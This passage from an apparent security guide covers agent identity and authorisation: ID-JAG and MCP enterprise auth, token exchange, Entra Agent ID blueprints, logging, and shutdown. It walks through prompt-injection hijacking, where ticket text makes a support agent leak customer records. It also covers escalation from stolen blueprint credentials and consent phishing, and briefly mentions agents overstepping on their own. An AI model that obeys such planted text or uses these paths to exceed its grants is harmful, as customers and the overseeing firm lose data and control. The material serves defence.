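These controls work when the agent asks for a new ID-JAG. Parecki and colleagues advise applications not to issue refresh tokens, which a program could use to renew access without returning to the directory. But the application chooses how long its access token lasts. In their examples, which are not recommended settings, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the application's token lasts a full day. With those values, an agent that the directory blocks at 9:05 could keep using a token it received at 9:00 until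 the next morning. A buyer should ask how long the application's tokens last and whether the firm can cancel them.

The directory also doesn't record what the agent does with the token. It can record permission to read parcels, but not whether the agent looked up one parcel or copied every address. It may not have the final scopes either, since the application can narrow them after the directory has approved the request. To reconstruct an incident, the firm needs the application's log as well as the directory's. An old consent that still works also doesn't appear in the directory's record of ID-JAGs.

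Removing the consent page may also let an agent connect to any administrator-approved application without the user noticing. Planted text could start such a connection as easily as the user could, and a consent page might have made an attentive user suspicious. South doubts that users would stay attentive, because people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex. Central approval therefore seems the better choice for a firm, provided administrators approve narrow scopes and don't enable every application for everyone.

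### Which products support it

The design is public and some products use it, but it isn't yet a finished standard. Version 04 of the ID-JAG document, dated 21 May 2026, is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The draft may still change, and it expires on 22 November 2026 unless a new version replaces it. ID-JAG builds on a more general design for carrying identity between organisations, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026), which was also still a draft in June.

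In the March version, Parecki and colleagues said that the process did not use a token for the acting agent. The May version allows the agent to send one but doesn't specify how the directory should check it or whether the ID-JAG should include the result. For now, the ID-JAG reliably identifies the user and the registered program. If one platform runs ten agents under a single registration, the delivery company may not be able to tell which agent made a request. Parecki and colleagues warn against treating the program's identity as the agent's.

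Much of the early support comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. South notes that MCP originally had no authentication and that its developers added it after user feedback. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains that, in the standard arrangement, each user authorises each server separately. The project considers this ideal for consumers but says it creates friction and security gaps in companies.

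An extension to the protocol uses the ID-JAG to move that decision to the company's directory. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June 2026 that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) describes the extension's aim as replacing separate consent prompts for each server with a single sign-in. The stable label does not cover the IETF draft on which the extension is built, so products may still have to change when the draft does.

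Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the company's version as the first implementation. An administrator authorises a connector (a link between Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and another application) once, and users then get access through their existing directory groups and roles. This gives members of an old group more access than they may realise, so an administrator should check who is in the group before attaching a connector.

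Support at launch was narrow. *EMA Readiness*, a personal post on a site for developers, lists one directory, Okta, and two clients, Claude and Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. It also counts seven connectors, including those for Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola and Linear. The post is weak evidence for a purchasing decision, but it suggests that Microsoft's adoption in Carleton's list may refer only to VS Code. Adoption in a code editor doesn't show that Entra can issue an ID-JAG, so a firm that uses Entra should ask Microsoft whether it can.

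Gateways may help firms whose own tools don't support the extension. Posta, Pathan and Kobler announce support for it in a gateway that connects agents to tools in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*. They argue that administrators, not individual users, should approve access to outside applications. Two of them work for Solo.io and the third for Okta, and both companies have an interest in that conclusion.

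In the ID-JAG process, the application can still refuse or narrow a request that the directory has approved, so the Agentic AI Foundation's description of the directory as the "authoritative decision-maker" for access to MCP servers is slightly too strong. The process works only if the firm's directory, the agent's program and the application all support it. Otherwise, the agent has to use the ordinary consent page or another credential.

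### Passing work from one agent to another

An agent may pass part of a task to another agent, which may pass it on again. Each hand-over should narrow the scope, so that no agent in the chain can do more for the user than the agent before it. Formally, Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ, where Sₖ is the set of pairs available after hand-over k.

Suppose the support agent, acting for the Northern clerk, asks a search agent to find earlier complaints about the same product. The support agent has customer-read, tickets-read and tickets-write, all limited to the North. The search agent needs only tickets-read for Northern tickets, so it gets only that. If planted text in an old ticket hijacks the search agent, the agent can't use the clerk's authority to open customer records or send replies.

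The support agent shouldn't simply forward its own token, because the search agent could then use all three pairs. Token exchange avoids this:

1. The support agent asks the directory for a token that only the search agent accepts, with the scope limited to tickets-read.
2. It sends that token to the search agent with the task.
3. The search agent authenticates to the directory and exchanges the token for one that the ticket system accepts, with the same scope or less.
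4. The ticket system checks the clerk's region and returns Northern tickets only.

Jones and colleagues allow a new token to have a narrower scope but don't require it, so the directory needs a rule to refuse any scope missing from the incoming token. A tester can check the rule by having the search agent request tickets-write in step 3. If the directory grants that scope, the chain is relying on the search agent not to request more access than it was given.

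A program should also request a separate token for each system. According to Jones and colleagues, a request that lists several scopes and several systems covers every scope at every system. If the support agent requests "read" and "write" for both the ticket system and the customer database, it is requesting four permissions. It needs only three, and the fourth, write access to the customer database, would let it change customers' records.

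The rule is harder to follow when the next agent can do something that the first can't, which is often why the first agent asks for help. Suppose a customer is waiting for a spare part, and the support agent asks the invoice agent whether the firm still owes the supplier money. The support agent has no ledger permissions, so under strict narrowing the invoice agent has no authority to answer. The firm could let the support agent check one invoice's status and pass that permission on. The support agent's grant would be larger, but both agents would still act within it.

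The firm could instead let the invoice agent answer with its own permissions. The invoice agent then has to check who is asking and what they are allowed to know. Otherwise, the support agent can use it to read anything in the invoice agent's part of the ledger. A reviewer should count whatever the support agent can obtain this way as part of its total access, even though its record lists no ledger permission.

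The "act" field can record the chain. In the ticket system's token, it would list the search agent as the current actor, with the support agent nested inside as the earlier one. Jones and colleagues say that a system must base its decision on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. Under the standard, the ticket system can log that the request came through the support agent but shouldn't refuse it for that reason. A firm that wants to stop certain agents from passing work to each other has to do so earlier, such as when the directory handles the exchange.

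### Cutting off a chain

Revoking the first token in a chain doesn't automatically revoke the others. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. A product can pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't require it.

Suppose every token lasts one hour. The search agent receives its token at 9:59, and the firm revokes the clerk's original token at 10:00. The search agent's token works until 10:59. If the search agent exchanges it at 10:58, the new token works until 11:58, almost two hours after the revocation. Each further exchange could add nearly another hour.

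The directory can prevent this growth by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. If the clerk's original token expires at 10:30, every token derived from it must expire by 10:30 too. This rule adds little overhead and requires no messages between systems, but long tasks may stop halfway and need a fresh token from the user.

To stop a delegation chain immediately, the directory has to record which token came from which and refuse to exchange any token derived from a revoked one. That prevents new tokens from being issued but doesn't cancel those already in use, so each system in the chain must also be notified of the revocation or check the token with the directory before acting. Checking each time lets the firm cut off access sooner, but every request then depends on the directory being available.

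### What remains without a standard

Chains that cross company boundaries are the least settled. An ID-JAG works between one directory and one application's authorisation server, and Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing it further down the chain. To get data from a customs broker, the delivery company's agent needs a new ID-JAG from a directory the broker trusts, or some other form of authority. Schwenkschuster's design repeats the exchange at each boundary. But the broker may not trust the firm's directory or have an account for the clerk. The delivery company's agent might then use its own account with the broker, and the clerk's limits would no longer apply.

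In October 2025, South found a similar gap between MCP servers and the services behind them. An agent can authenticate to an MCP server in a standard way, but the server often uses custom code to authenticate to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub. The new extension governs access to the MCP server. A reviewer still has to check whose account the server uses to call the service, because a shared account can undo the separation.

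Two proposals deal with how to record who acted. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing standards don't consistently represent the acting agent across the different kinds of token in a chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, say that products also lack common rules for extending, disclosing and checking the list of earlier agents. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether the recipient can verify it cryptographically. Both proposals are individual drafts, so a firm shouldn't expect two vendors' products to agree on these records yet.

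A verified record would show which agents handled a request, but not whether planted text had changed the task along the way. South also says that delegation chains lack clear mechanisms for narrowing scope, and a better record wouldn't fix that.

If the product allows it, a firm can set its own rules in its directory without waiting for a standard. The directory can refuse wider scopes, cap expiry times and limit the number of hand-overs, but these rules don't bind another company's directory. When work leaves the firm, the safest choice is to give the outside agent a token for one narrow operation, or to send it only the data it needs and no token.

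## Protecting the people and settings that control agent identities

Narrow permissions limit an agent, but they don't limit a person who can sign in as that agent. Anyone who can add a credential to an agent's identity can use that credential to sign in as the agent. Anyone who can change the identity's owner can often do the same by making themselves the owner and then adding a credential. Someone who misuses an administrator's account could therefore do damage through every agent that administrator could sign in as.

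In the invented firm, the integrations engineer has no permission to read customers' records. But the engineer owns the support agent's blueprint, so they could add a credential to it, sign in as the agent and read all 12,000 records. An attacker who took over the engineer's account could do the same. In either case, the customer database would log the reads under the agent's name.

People can also control an agent without touching its credential. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents in Copilot Studio that use their builder's credentials. A colleague with edit rights may be able to change such an agent's instructions or tools, and the agent will follow the new instructions with the builder's access. Shamir's employer, SpecterOps, sells software that maps such attack paths, but a firm can start by listing everyone who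 can edit each agent.

### One credential for many agents

Datadog Security Labs described the risk of a blueprint's shared credential in June 2026. An ordinary application has one identity in each tenant that uses it, but a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant. If two tenants use the same blueprint, one credential could authenticate 500 agents. The credential also becomes more valuable to a thief whenever someone adds an agent or expands an existing agent's access.

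Datadog demonstrated the risk with a parent company and a subsidiary that had separate tenants. The attacker started with an account at the parent company that had the Agent ID Administrator role, which manages all agents in a tenant. The subsidiary had used one of the parent's blueprints to create an agent that issued temporary passes to employees who were locked out. The blueprint looked harmless in the parent's tenant because it had no agents there. The attacker could add a credential to the blueprint, sign in as the subsidiary's agent, and issue a pass for one of the subsidiary's Global Administrators. The pass replaced both the password and the second factor, so it gave the attacker full control of the subsidiary's tenant.

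This scenario was staged, and the last step worked only because the agent could issue passes for administrators. If the agent's permissions had been narrower, the attacker would still have impersonated it but would not have gained control of the tenant that way.

Keeping credentials on the blueprint blocks a common way of taking over ordinary service principals because, as Datadog notes, nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity. It also gives defenders fewer places to watch, although each one matters more.

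A managed identity doesn't solve the problem either. Datadog says a blueprint can have several types of credential at once, so an attacker who controls the blueprint can add a secret alongside the managed identity.

### When separate blueprints are worth the work

If all three of the invented firm's agents shared one blueprint, the 8 pairs exposed by the old shared account would be exposed again. Giving each agent its own blueprint restores the division, but only if each blueprint has a different credential. Microsoft advises against reusing credentials across unrelated blueprints.

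Separate blueprints also need separate owners. The table shows how many pairs an attacker would gain through the agents in each arrangement, assuming the firm has closed the coding agent's route through the deployment pipeline.

| What the attacker does | One blueprint | Three blueprints, same owner | Three blueprints, different owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacks one agent with planted text | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
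| Steals one blueprint's credential | 8 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Takes over one owner's account | 8 | 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Takes over an Agent ID Administrator's account | 8 | 8 | 8 |

No arrangement of blueprints protects against someone who can control them all, so a firm has to limit how many people have that power and protect their accounts.

Microsoft's default is one blueprint per trust boundary, but the firm decides where each boundary lies. In Microsoft's example, a retailer's three product agents can share a blueprint because the same team built them and they run in the same environment. Agents that run on different platforms or belong to different teams should have separate blueprints.

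Microsoft also lists needs that don't justify another blueprint, such as blocking one agent or keeping its log entries separate. Giving each agent its own identity already meets these needs.

Each extra blueprint needs its own credential, sponsor and permission settings, and should have a technical owner. If a firm with 40 agents used certificates and gave each agent its own blueprint, it would have at least 40 certificates to renew each year. Grouping the agents under five blueprints would reduce that minimum to five.

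A firm that can manage only one extra blueprint should usually give it to the agent with the most dangerous permission, which should usually also be the first to leave a shared account. In the invented firm, this is the invoice agent. Giving the other two agents separate blueprints would then reduce their exposure from 5 points to 3 for one and 2 for the other, which may not be worth the work if they run on the same server.

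### Who can take control of a blueprint

Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests to find out who could change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities. It tried 14 actions, such as adding a secret or an owner, with different directory roles, object relationships and API permissions. Only 60 attempts succeeded, about 13 per cent, but these included several ways to take over a blueprint:

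| Role, relationship or permission | What it could do in Compass's tests |
|---|---|
| Blueprint owner | Make every tested change to the blueprint |
| Agent ID Administrator | Make every tested change to the blueprint |
| AI Administrator | Make every tested change to the blueprint |
| AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All | Make every tested change to the blueprint |
| AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All | Add secrets and federated credentials |
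| Sponsor | Add more sponsors |
| Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator | Nothing to agent objects |

A federated credential is a setting that makes Entra accept proof of identity from another trusted identity or platform. Adding one can therefore be as powerful as adding a secret.

Owners can be a weak point because a firm may protect their accounts less carefully than its administrators' accounts. Compass started from a blueprint owner's account, added a credential to sign in as an agent, and then used the agent to create a Global Administrator.

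Sponsors could not become the agent in these tests, but Microsoft still lets them disable an agent or request more access for it. An approver therefore shouldn't treat a sponsor's request as proof that the agent needs the access.

The reassuring result for Application Administrators applies only to agents registered in Agent ID. These administrators can still take over agents registered as ordinary applications. They might also reach a blueprint by taking over an application that has one of the two permissions in the table.

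Some of these results may be out of date. EntraDiff's *What's new in Microsoft Entra RBAC documentation* (2026) shows that Microsoft updated its entries for AI Administrator and Agent ID Administrator in June, after Compass's tests in May. Datadog's July list of roles to restrict includes Agent ID Administrator but not AI Administrator. A firm can check whether each role can add credentials by giving it to a test account and trying to add one to an unused blueprint.

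The Agent ID Developer role also needs checking. According to Microsoft, this role can add a federated credential to a blueprint, while adding a secret or certificate requires the Agent ID Administrator role. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* describes the developer role as managing blueprints that the developer owns. This power is narrower, but a developer who owns a dangerous agent's blueprint can still use it to take over the agent.

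### A role that reached beyond agents

Until April 2026, anyone with the Agent ID Administrator role could also take control of service principals unrelated to agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the security company Silverfort, explains that they could become the owner of such a service principal, add a credential and sign in as it. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a service principal with the Global Administrator role.

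Silverfort suspects the flaw arose because agent identities are a kind of service principal. The role needed permission to change the owners of agent objects, but Entra apparently applied that permission to other service principals too. An attempt to change the owners of application objects, which Entra handles separately, failed.

Silverfort reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 9 April that the fix was in place everywhere. SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges* dates Silverfort's publication to 23 April. The headline is misleading because the flaw benefited anyone who controlled an account with the administrator role, not agents in general.

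Silverfort found at least one privileged service principal in about 99 per cent of the customer tenants it examined. These were only possible targets, because an attacker also needed the Agent ID Administrator role, which Silverfort said was not yet in wide use. The chief executive of another security company therefore went too far in telling SC Media that the figure meant the conditions for the attack existed in virtually every organisation using Entra.

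The fix blocks new attempts but doesn't show whether someone used the flaw earlier. Jacob Warner, an IT director quoted by SC Media, said security teams had to search for suspicious owner additions made before the fix. If a firm no longer has logs from that period, it can list the current owners and credentials of its privileged service principals and find someone who can explain each one.

Semperis, another identity-security company, describes the flaw as one of a series of cases where Entra roles allowed more than their descriptions suggested. In 2024, it reported that application administrators could use some of Microsoft's own service principals to add people to privileged roles. Administrators should therefore test what a new role can do before assigning it widely. They also shouldn't rely on the interface to identify dangerous roles, because Silverfort found that Entra's admin pages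 did not mark Agent ID Administrator as privileged, although the documentation did.

### Permissions missing from the agent's record

Someone who controls a blueprint may also be able to change its agents' permissions without changing their individual records. An agent's effective permissions are those granted to it directly, plus any that an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal and that the blueprint allows agents to inherit. The agent's own record shows only the permissions granted directly.

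Suppose the firm's three agents share a blueprint that lets them inherit every application permission for Microsoft Graph. An administrator who wants the invoice agent to read mail grants that permission to the blueprint principal. All three agents inherit it and can read every mailbox in the tenant, including the support and coding agents. A reviewer looking at the coding agent's record would still see only its repository permissions.

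To avoid this, the firm should grant permissions directly to the agent that needs them and use inheritance only for access that every agent under the blueprint needs. Microsoft gives the example of an agent for sensitive administrative tasks. Its developer makes its powerful permissions non-inheritable, so each installation requires a new decision about whether to grant them.

Microsoft says an agent's inherited permissions appear only in its tokens, but Semperis found that the beta version of Microsoft Graph lists them too. The stable version doesn't, so an audit tool that uses it may miss part of an agent's access.

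A reviewer can instead compare the blueprint's inheritance settings with the blueprint principal's grants, then inspect tokens from a test run, one for each system the agent uses. A token issued for Graph won't show the agent's permissions on the ledger.

Agent identities can inherit both application and delegated permissions. Datadog's June article mentions only delegated permissions, but Microsoft's documentation and Compass's tests include both. A reviewer who checked only delegated permissions would miss application permissions, which work without a user.

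The initial approval screen may also be incomplete. Microsoft says a developer can later request a permission that wasn't on the blueprint's original list. If an administrator approves it and the blueprint allows inheritance for that system, existing and future agents get the permission.

The blueprint principal's permission to create agents can be hidden too. Compass found it in the principal's tokens even when neither the portal nor Graph showed that anyone had granted it. An attacker who stole the blueprint's credential could therefore create another agent with the same inherited permissions, even if an administrator had disabled the existing agents.

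### Approving another company's blueprint

A vendor can publish one blueprint for many customers. When a customer's administrator approves it, Entra creates a blueprint principal in the customer's tenant, but the vendor still controls the blueprint's credential. Datadog compares granting permissions to such an agent with granting them to the vendor's tenant. The customer can't see or replace the credential and gets no alert if an attacker adds another one at the vendor.

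If the invented firm's helpdesk vendor used one blueprint for 200 customers, each with one support agent, a stolen credential for that blueprint could expose all 200 agents. The firm can't secure the vendor's tenant, but it can limit what its own support agent can reach.

An attacker can also publish a malicious blueprint and persuade someone to approve it. Compass tested this with a blueprint from another tenant and created an agent that inherited permission to add credentials to existing applications. Entra required a sponsor for the new agent, but Compass only had to supply a real user's sign-in name, so the sponsor listed on an agent's record may not know the agent exists.

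Proofpoint, a security company, calls a similar technique "BluePhishing". TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* says the victim receives a link to a genuine Microsoft approval page, so checking for a fake website doesn't help. IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* says the research was a proof of concept and did not report a criminal campaign, although TechRadar's headline refers to criminals using the technique.

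Only an administrator with the right privileges can approve application permissions for the whole organisation. The firm's settings may also let ordinary employees approve some delegated permissions. Requiring an administrator to review every outside agent stops employees from approving those agents' permissions themselves, but the administrator still has to understand the request.

Datadog recommends asking whether the firm can create its own version of an outside blueprint. The vendor's platform may still need a credential for that version, so a break-in at the vendor could expose the agent. But the credential would be separate from other customers' credentials, and the firm could replace it.

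If the firm has to use the vendor's blueprint, its sign-in logs can show whether the vendor authenticates with a client secret, which Microsoft advises against in production. The logs show only credentials that have been used, so they won't show a secret that an attacker has added but not used.

### A checklist for control

The most useful alert is for a new credential on a blueprint. Datadog says Entra logs this as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management", the same event it uses for ordinary applications, so the alert needs to identify which object changed. If the firm has three blueprints and replaces each credential once a year, it should expect three of these changes a year. If there is a fourth, someone other than the owner of the account that made it should explain why.

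Owner changes also need an alert. An attacker who briefly controls an owner's account can add a second owner and keep access after the firm secures the first account.

The firm should check the owners' accounts as well as whether the owner field is filled in. Semperis notes that Entra's overview page counts agents with no owner or sponsor but misses those whose owner or sponsor has a disabled account. Microsoft also allows guests and service principals to be owners. If a service principal owns a blueprint, anyone who can control that service principal can also control the blueprint.

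| Area | What to check | Satisfactory result |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling roles | Who has Agent ID Administrator, AI Administrator or a custom role that can change blueprint credentials? | A short list of people, each with a current reason and strong sign-in protection |
| Controlling roles | Which programs have either of the two blueprint permissions in Compass's table? | Only programs that manage blueprints, and no ordinary agents |
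| Controlling roles | Can every user create blueprints? | No, unless the firm has chosen to allow it |
| Owners | Is each owner a current employee who needs technical control? | Yes, with any guest or service principal justified separately |
| Owners | Does the protection on the owner's account match the agents' combined reach? | Owners of powerful agents have the same protection as administrators |
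| Owners | Does one person own several high-risk blueprints? | Different owners where possible |
| Alerts | Does a test credential or owner change reach the right person? | Yes, and the recipient isn't the person who made the change |
| Alerts | Do new permission grants, inheritance changes and role assignments raise alerts? | Yes, if they happen outside the approved deployment process |
| Outside blueprints | Who publishes it, and what is it for? | The firm has confirmed both through a contact it already trusts |
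| Outside blueprints | What could the publisher's credential reach in this tenant? | The list includes inherited permissions, and the sponsor accepts the risk |
| Outside blueprints | How does the publisher protect the credential and report a break-in? | No client secret in production, and a named contact for incidents |
| Outside blueprints | Could a local blueprint do the same job? | The firm uses one, or has recorded why it can't |

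## Monitoring, revoking and retiring an agent's access

To stop a misbehaving agent quickly, a firm has to be able to identify it, so the firm's logs must record who acted, for whom, under which permission and on what. How quickly the agent loses access also depends on the systems it was using, because many accept a token until it expires, even after the firm has disabled the agent in the directory.

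### What the logs have to record

Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. It also recommends a correlation ID, an identifier that every system copies into its entries for the same task. For one request by the invented firm's support agent, the full record could look like this:

| Question | Field | Example |
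|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent identity and run number | support-agent, run 118 |
| For whom? | User, if any | None |
| Under which permission? | Role or scope | customer-read |
| On what? | System and record | Customer database, record 4471 |
| What happened? | Operation and result | Read, allowed |
| When and from where? | Time and network address | 10:04, helpdesk vendor's platform |
| Which task led to it? | Correlation ID | ticket-5121 |

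The record of what an agent did is spread across several logs. The directory records each token it issues but not what the agent does with it. If the agent reads from a customer database, the database records the read. The agent's own program records the task, the tools it called and the text it was reading. Some firms keep only the language model's replies. Microsoft calls such a log useless for an investigation because it omits the tool calls and the permissions behind them.

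### One incident, traced twice

Suppose a stranger sends the helpdesk a ticket at 10:00 containing instructions for the support agent to look up other customers and paste their details into its reply. The agent reads 300 records at 10:04. More tickets like it arrive until 14:00, when an employee notices the replies and the firm disables the agent's account.

| Log | On the shared account | With separate identities |
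|---|---|---|
| Directory | agent-service-account received a token | support-agent received a token for the customer database |
| Customer database | agent-service-account read 300 records | support-agent read 300 records |
| Support agent's platform | Run 118 looked up 300 customers for ticket 5121 | Run 118 looked up 300 customers for ticket 5121 |

With the shared account, the investigator starts with a database entry that any of the three agents, or a thief with the shared secret, could have caused. They have to collect all three agents' run logs and look for an agent that was reading customer records at 10:04. The network address may help, since the support agent runs on the vendor's platform, but it wouldn't distinguish between two agents on the same server.

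When each agent has its own identity, the database entry identifies the support agent, so the investigator opens only that agent's run log, finds ticket 5121 and reads the planted text. The directory and database records can't reveal the hijacking, because every request was valid.

A correlation ID would also connect the entries on a shared account, but only if every program that uses the account records one. An entry without one could have come from any of those programs.

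Even when agents have separate identities, an investigator may need several logs to work out what happened. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* works through a scenario from May 2026 in which an agent added a secret to a blueprint that wasn't its own. Entra's audit log recorded the agent and the blueprint, but it had no network address and listed the agent as "notAgentic". The log of requests to Microsoft Graph contained the address and the permission. Only the sign-in log showed that the actor was an agent identity and linked it to its own blueprint.

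The Graph and sign-in entries shared a token identifier, so Graeber could match them directly. The audit entry had no matching field, so he matched it by agent and time. Its timestamp was about a minute later than the Graph entry's, and a busy agent could send many requests in that minute.

Agent ID was still in preview at the time, and Microsoft's documentation remains inconsistent. Microsoft describes one audit log field that distinguishes agents and another that identifies their blueprint, but also says the log doesn't distinguish agents by default. An administrator can check what the log records by making a harmless change with a test agent. According to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, older alert rules don't recognise the new agent types, so those rules also need attention.

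### Signals of misuse and false alarms

Microsoft recommends alerts for sudden bursts of token requests, access to unexpected systems, sign-ins from unfamiliar networks and repeated failures to get a token. Each of these can also have an innocent cause:

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New resource | A thief or hijacked agent is exploring | The team added a tool |
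| Burst of token requests | A thief is running a script | The agent is clearing a backlog |
| Unfamiliar network | Someone is using a stolen credential elsewhere | The host moved to another region |
| Repeated refusals | Someone is testing what the agent can reach | An administrator removed a permission it needs |

A sign-in from an unfamiliar network is a good sign of credential theft, but this check rarely reveals a hijacked agent, which keeps running in its usual place. Checking for bursts of token requests can also miss hijacking, because a program normally reuses a token until it expires. The support agent could read all 12,000 customer records with one token, and the directory would record one ordinary sign-in. To catch that, the firm has to use the customer database's log to count the records the agent reads.

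False alarms are common because an agent chooses its own steps, which makes its normal behaviour more varied than a fixed script's. A strange question may lead the support agent to a tool it hasn't used for months. If 1 per cent of its 400 daily tickets look unusual, the firm gets 4 alerts a day, or 1,460 a year. A single real attack that year would be easy to miss among them.

Microsoft's ID Protection, which flags risky accounts in Entra, has a feature called Learning Mode to reduce noise. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that it suppresses behavioural alerts for agents with too little history, including agents that have been inactive for a while. A separate detection looks for malicious behaviour in the meantime. That detection matters for forgotten agents, because an attacker who starts using one may benefit from the suppressed alerts.

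When an agent acts for a signed-in user, ID Protection attributes the risk to the user. An administrator who checks only the list of risky agents could therefore miss a hijacked agent that was acting for a user.

Fixed rules based on the agent's purpose usually cause fewer false alarms than comparisons with its past behaviour. The support agent never needs the ledger, so any request for a ledger token should trigger an alert. It also rarely needs more than a few customer records per ticket, so its program could stop the run at 10 records.

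Detection alone doesn't block anything. Microsoft describes ID Protection and Conditional Access as inseparable because ID Protection supplies the risk level and Conditional Access acts on it. Even with a blocking rule, the response may come late. Before the June 2026 revision, all six types of agent detection that Microsoft listed worked offline, after the activity had taken place.

### The shutdown sequence

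Once the firm decides to cut an agent off, it should follow these steps. If the agent is still doing harm, different people can take steps 1 and 4 at the same time.

1. **Disable the identity.** In Entra, an Agent ID Administrator can do this from the list of agent identities. The sponsor can do it too, but needs an owner or administrator to reverse it, according to Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). If the agent has a paired user account, the administrator should disable both. The software vendor Rencore warns that an agent can keep its own permissions after someone has turned off only its user account.
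2. **Revoke grants and refresh tokens.** The administrator removes the agent's permissions on each target system, along with any consents and refresh tokens that let it act for users. Removing a permission at the target can work faster than disabling the identity, provided the target looks up permissions on each request instead of reading them from the token.
3. **Replace third-party keys.** An outside service that accepts an API key doesn't check the directory, so the key keeps working until someone cancels it at that service. If other agents use the same key, they need the new one first, or they will stop too.
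4. **Stop running sessions.** Someone has to end the agent's processes, cancel its queued jobs and schedules, and close any browser sessions it has open. They should save its run log and memory first, because some platforms delete these when a session ends.
5. **Confirm refusal at the target.** The firm should send a harmless request with a token issued before the shutdown and check that each system refuses it. An absence of new log entries isn't enough, because a stopped agent sends no requests, while a thief may simply be waiting.

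Deleting an agent's service principal may not end its access. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, on michev.info, describes a test in which a Microsoft 365 practitioner deleted an application's service principal and could still send requests to Graph with its token. The post is undated and Microsoft may have changed this behaviour, but the test takes only a few minutes to repeat.

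Microsoft advises practising how to shut an agent down and undo what it did. A drill also shows whether anyone knows where all the third-party keys are.

### Disabling one agent or its whole blueprint

If planted text hijacked one agent, or the agent overstepped on its own, disabling that agent is usually enough. The other agents under its blueprint can keep working, unless they read the same tickets.

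If someone has stolen the blueprint's credential or added another, the firm has to disable the blueprint, because disabling a single agent would leave the attacker with access to the others. Before turning the blueprint back on, the owner should remove any credential nobody can explain and replace the original. Graeber suggests searching the sign-in log for an added secret's identifier to see whether anyone has used the secret.

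Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint instantly blocks all its agents, which can interrupt unrelated work. If the invented firm kept all three agents under one blueprint, disabling it after a leak from the coding agent's server would also stop invoices and customer support. Entradiff records that the command for a blueprint used by several tenants is now "Disable in all tenants" and can make agents fail in the other tenants. A customer can't use that command on a vendor's blueprint, so it should disable the blueprint principal in its own tenant and the agents under it.

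A firm that doesn't yet know which agents are affected can block them all. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three Conditional Access rules. The first blocks agent identities, the second blocks agents' user accounts, and the third blocks users from signing in to agents. The third is needed because the first doesn't cover agents that act for users. Microsoft recommends running the rules in report-only mode first, so an administrator should prepare them before an incident.

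These rules don't stop agents registered as ordinary applications. Microsoft also warns that a long block may push teams to build agents that way, which would make them harder to find.

### How long the exposure lasts

Disabling an identity normally prevents it from getting new tokens but doesn't cancel those it already has. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* describes this for ordinary applications, whose existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

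Someone who has the credential can get a last access token just before the firm disables the identity, and that token works until it expires. The exposure can therefore last up to D + L, where D is the time from the start of the abuse until the firm disables the identity, and L is the lifetime of a token. In the incident above, D is 240 minutes. With 60-minute tokens, a token issued at 13:59 would work until 14:59, so the exposure could last almost 300 minutes.

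| What the attacker has | Exposure with 60-minute tokens | Exposure with 10-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The credential, disabled after 240 minutes | Up to 300 minutes | Up to 250 minutes |
| The credential, disabled after 120 minutes | Up to 180 minutes | Up to 130 minutes |
| One unbound token | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |

An attacker who hijacks an agent can keep its access for as long as one who steals its credential, because the agent can keep requesting tokens. Stopping the agent's program may end the exposure sooner, unless the attacker has copied a token. A stolen token expires on schedule even if nobody notices the theft.

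Shorter token lifetimes therefore help most against token theft, reducing the maximum exposure by five-sixths. They reduce it by only a sixth, from 300 minutes to 250, when the credential itself is stolen. Halving the detection time in that case saves 120 minutes, more than twice as much.

The calculation assumes that disabling takes effect at once, that tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, and that the attacker hasn't added another credential in the meantime. It also assumes that the attacker can't exchange a token for one that lasts longer. An outside application may issue tokens that last much longer than the directory's, and the exposure continues until the last token still in use expires.

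Microsoft lets administrators set access tokens to last between 10 minutes and a day. With ten-minute tokens, an agent that works around the clock would need at least 144 a day for each system, compared with 24 if they lasted an hour, and a brief directory outage would interrupt it sooner. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes as a general remedy but gave them up because they made services less reliable without removing the risk.

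### Systems that refuse a token early

A target system needs updated information to refuse a token before it expires. It could query the directory about every token it receives, which OAuth calls introspection. Entra doesn't offer this because Microsoft considers an extra request for every call too much overhead. Entra also doesn't support OAuth's standard request for revoking a token. That request notifies only the directory, so a target that checks tokens by itself would not detect the revocation.

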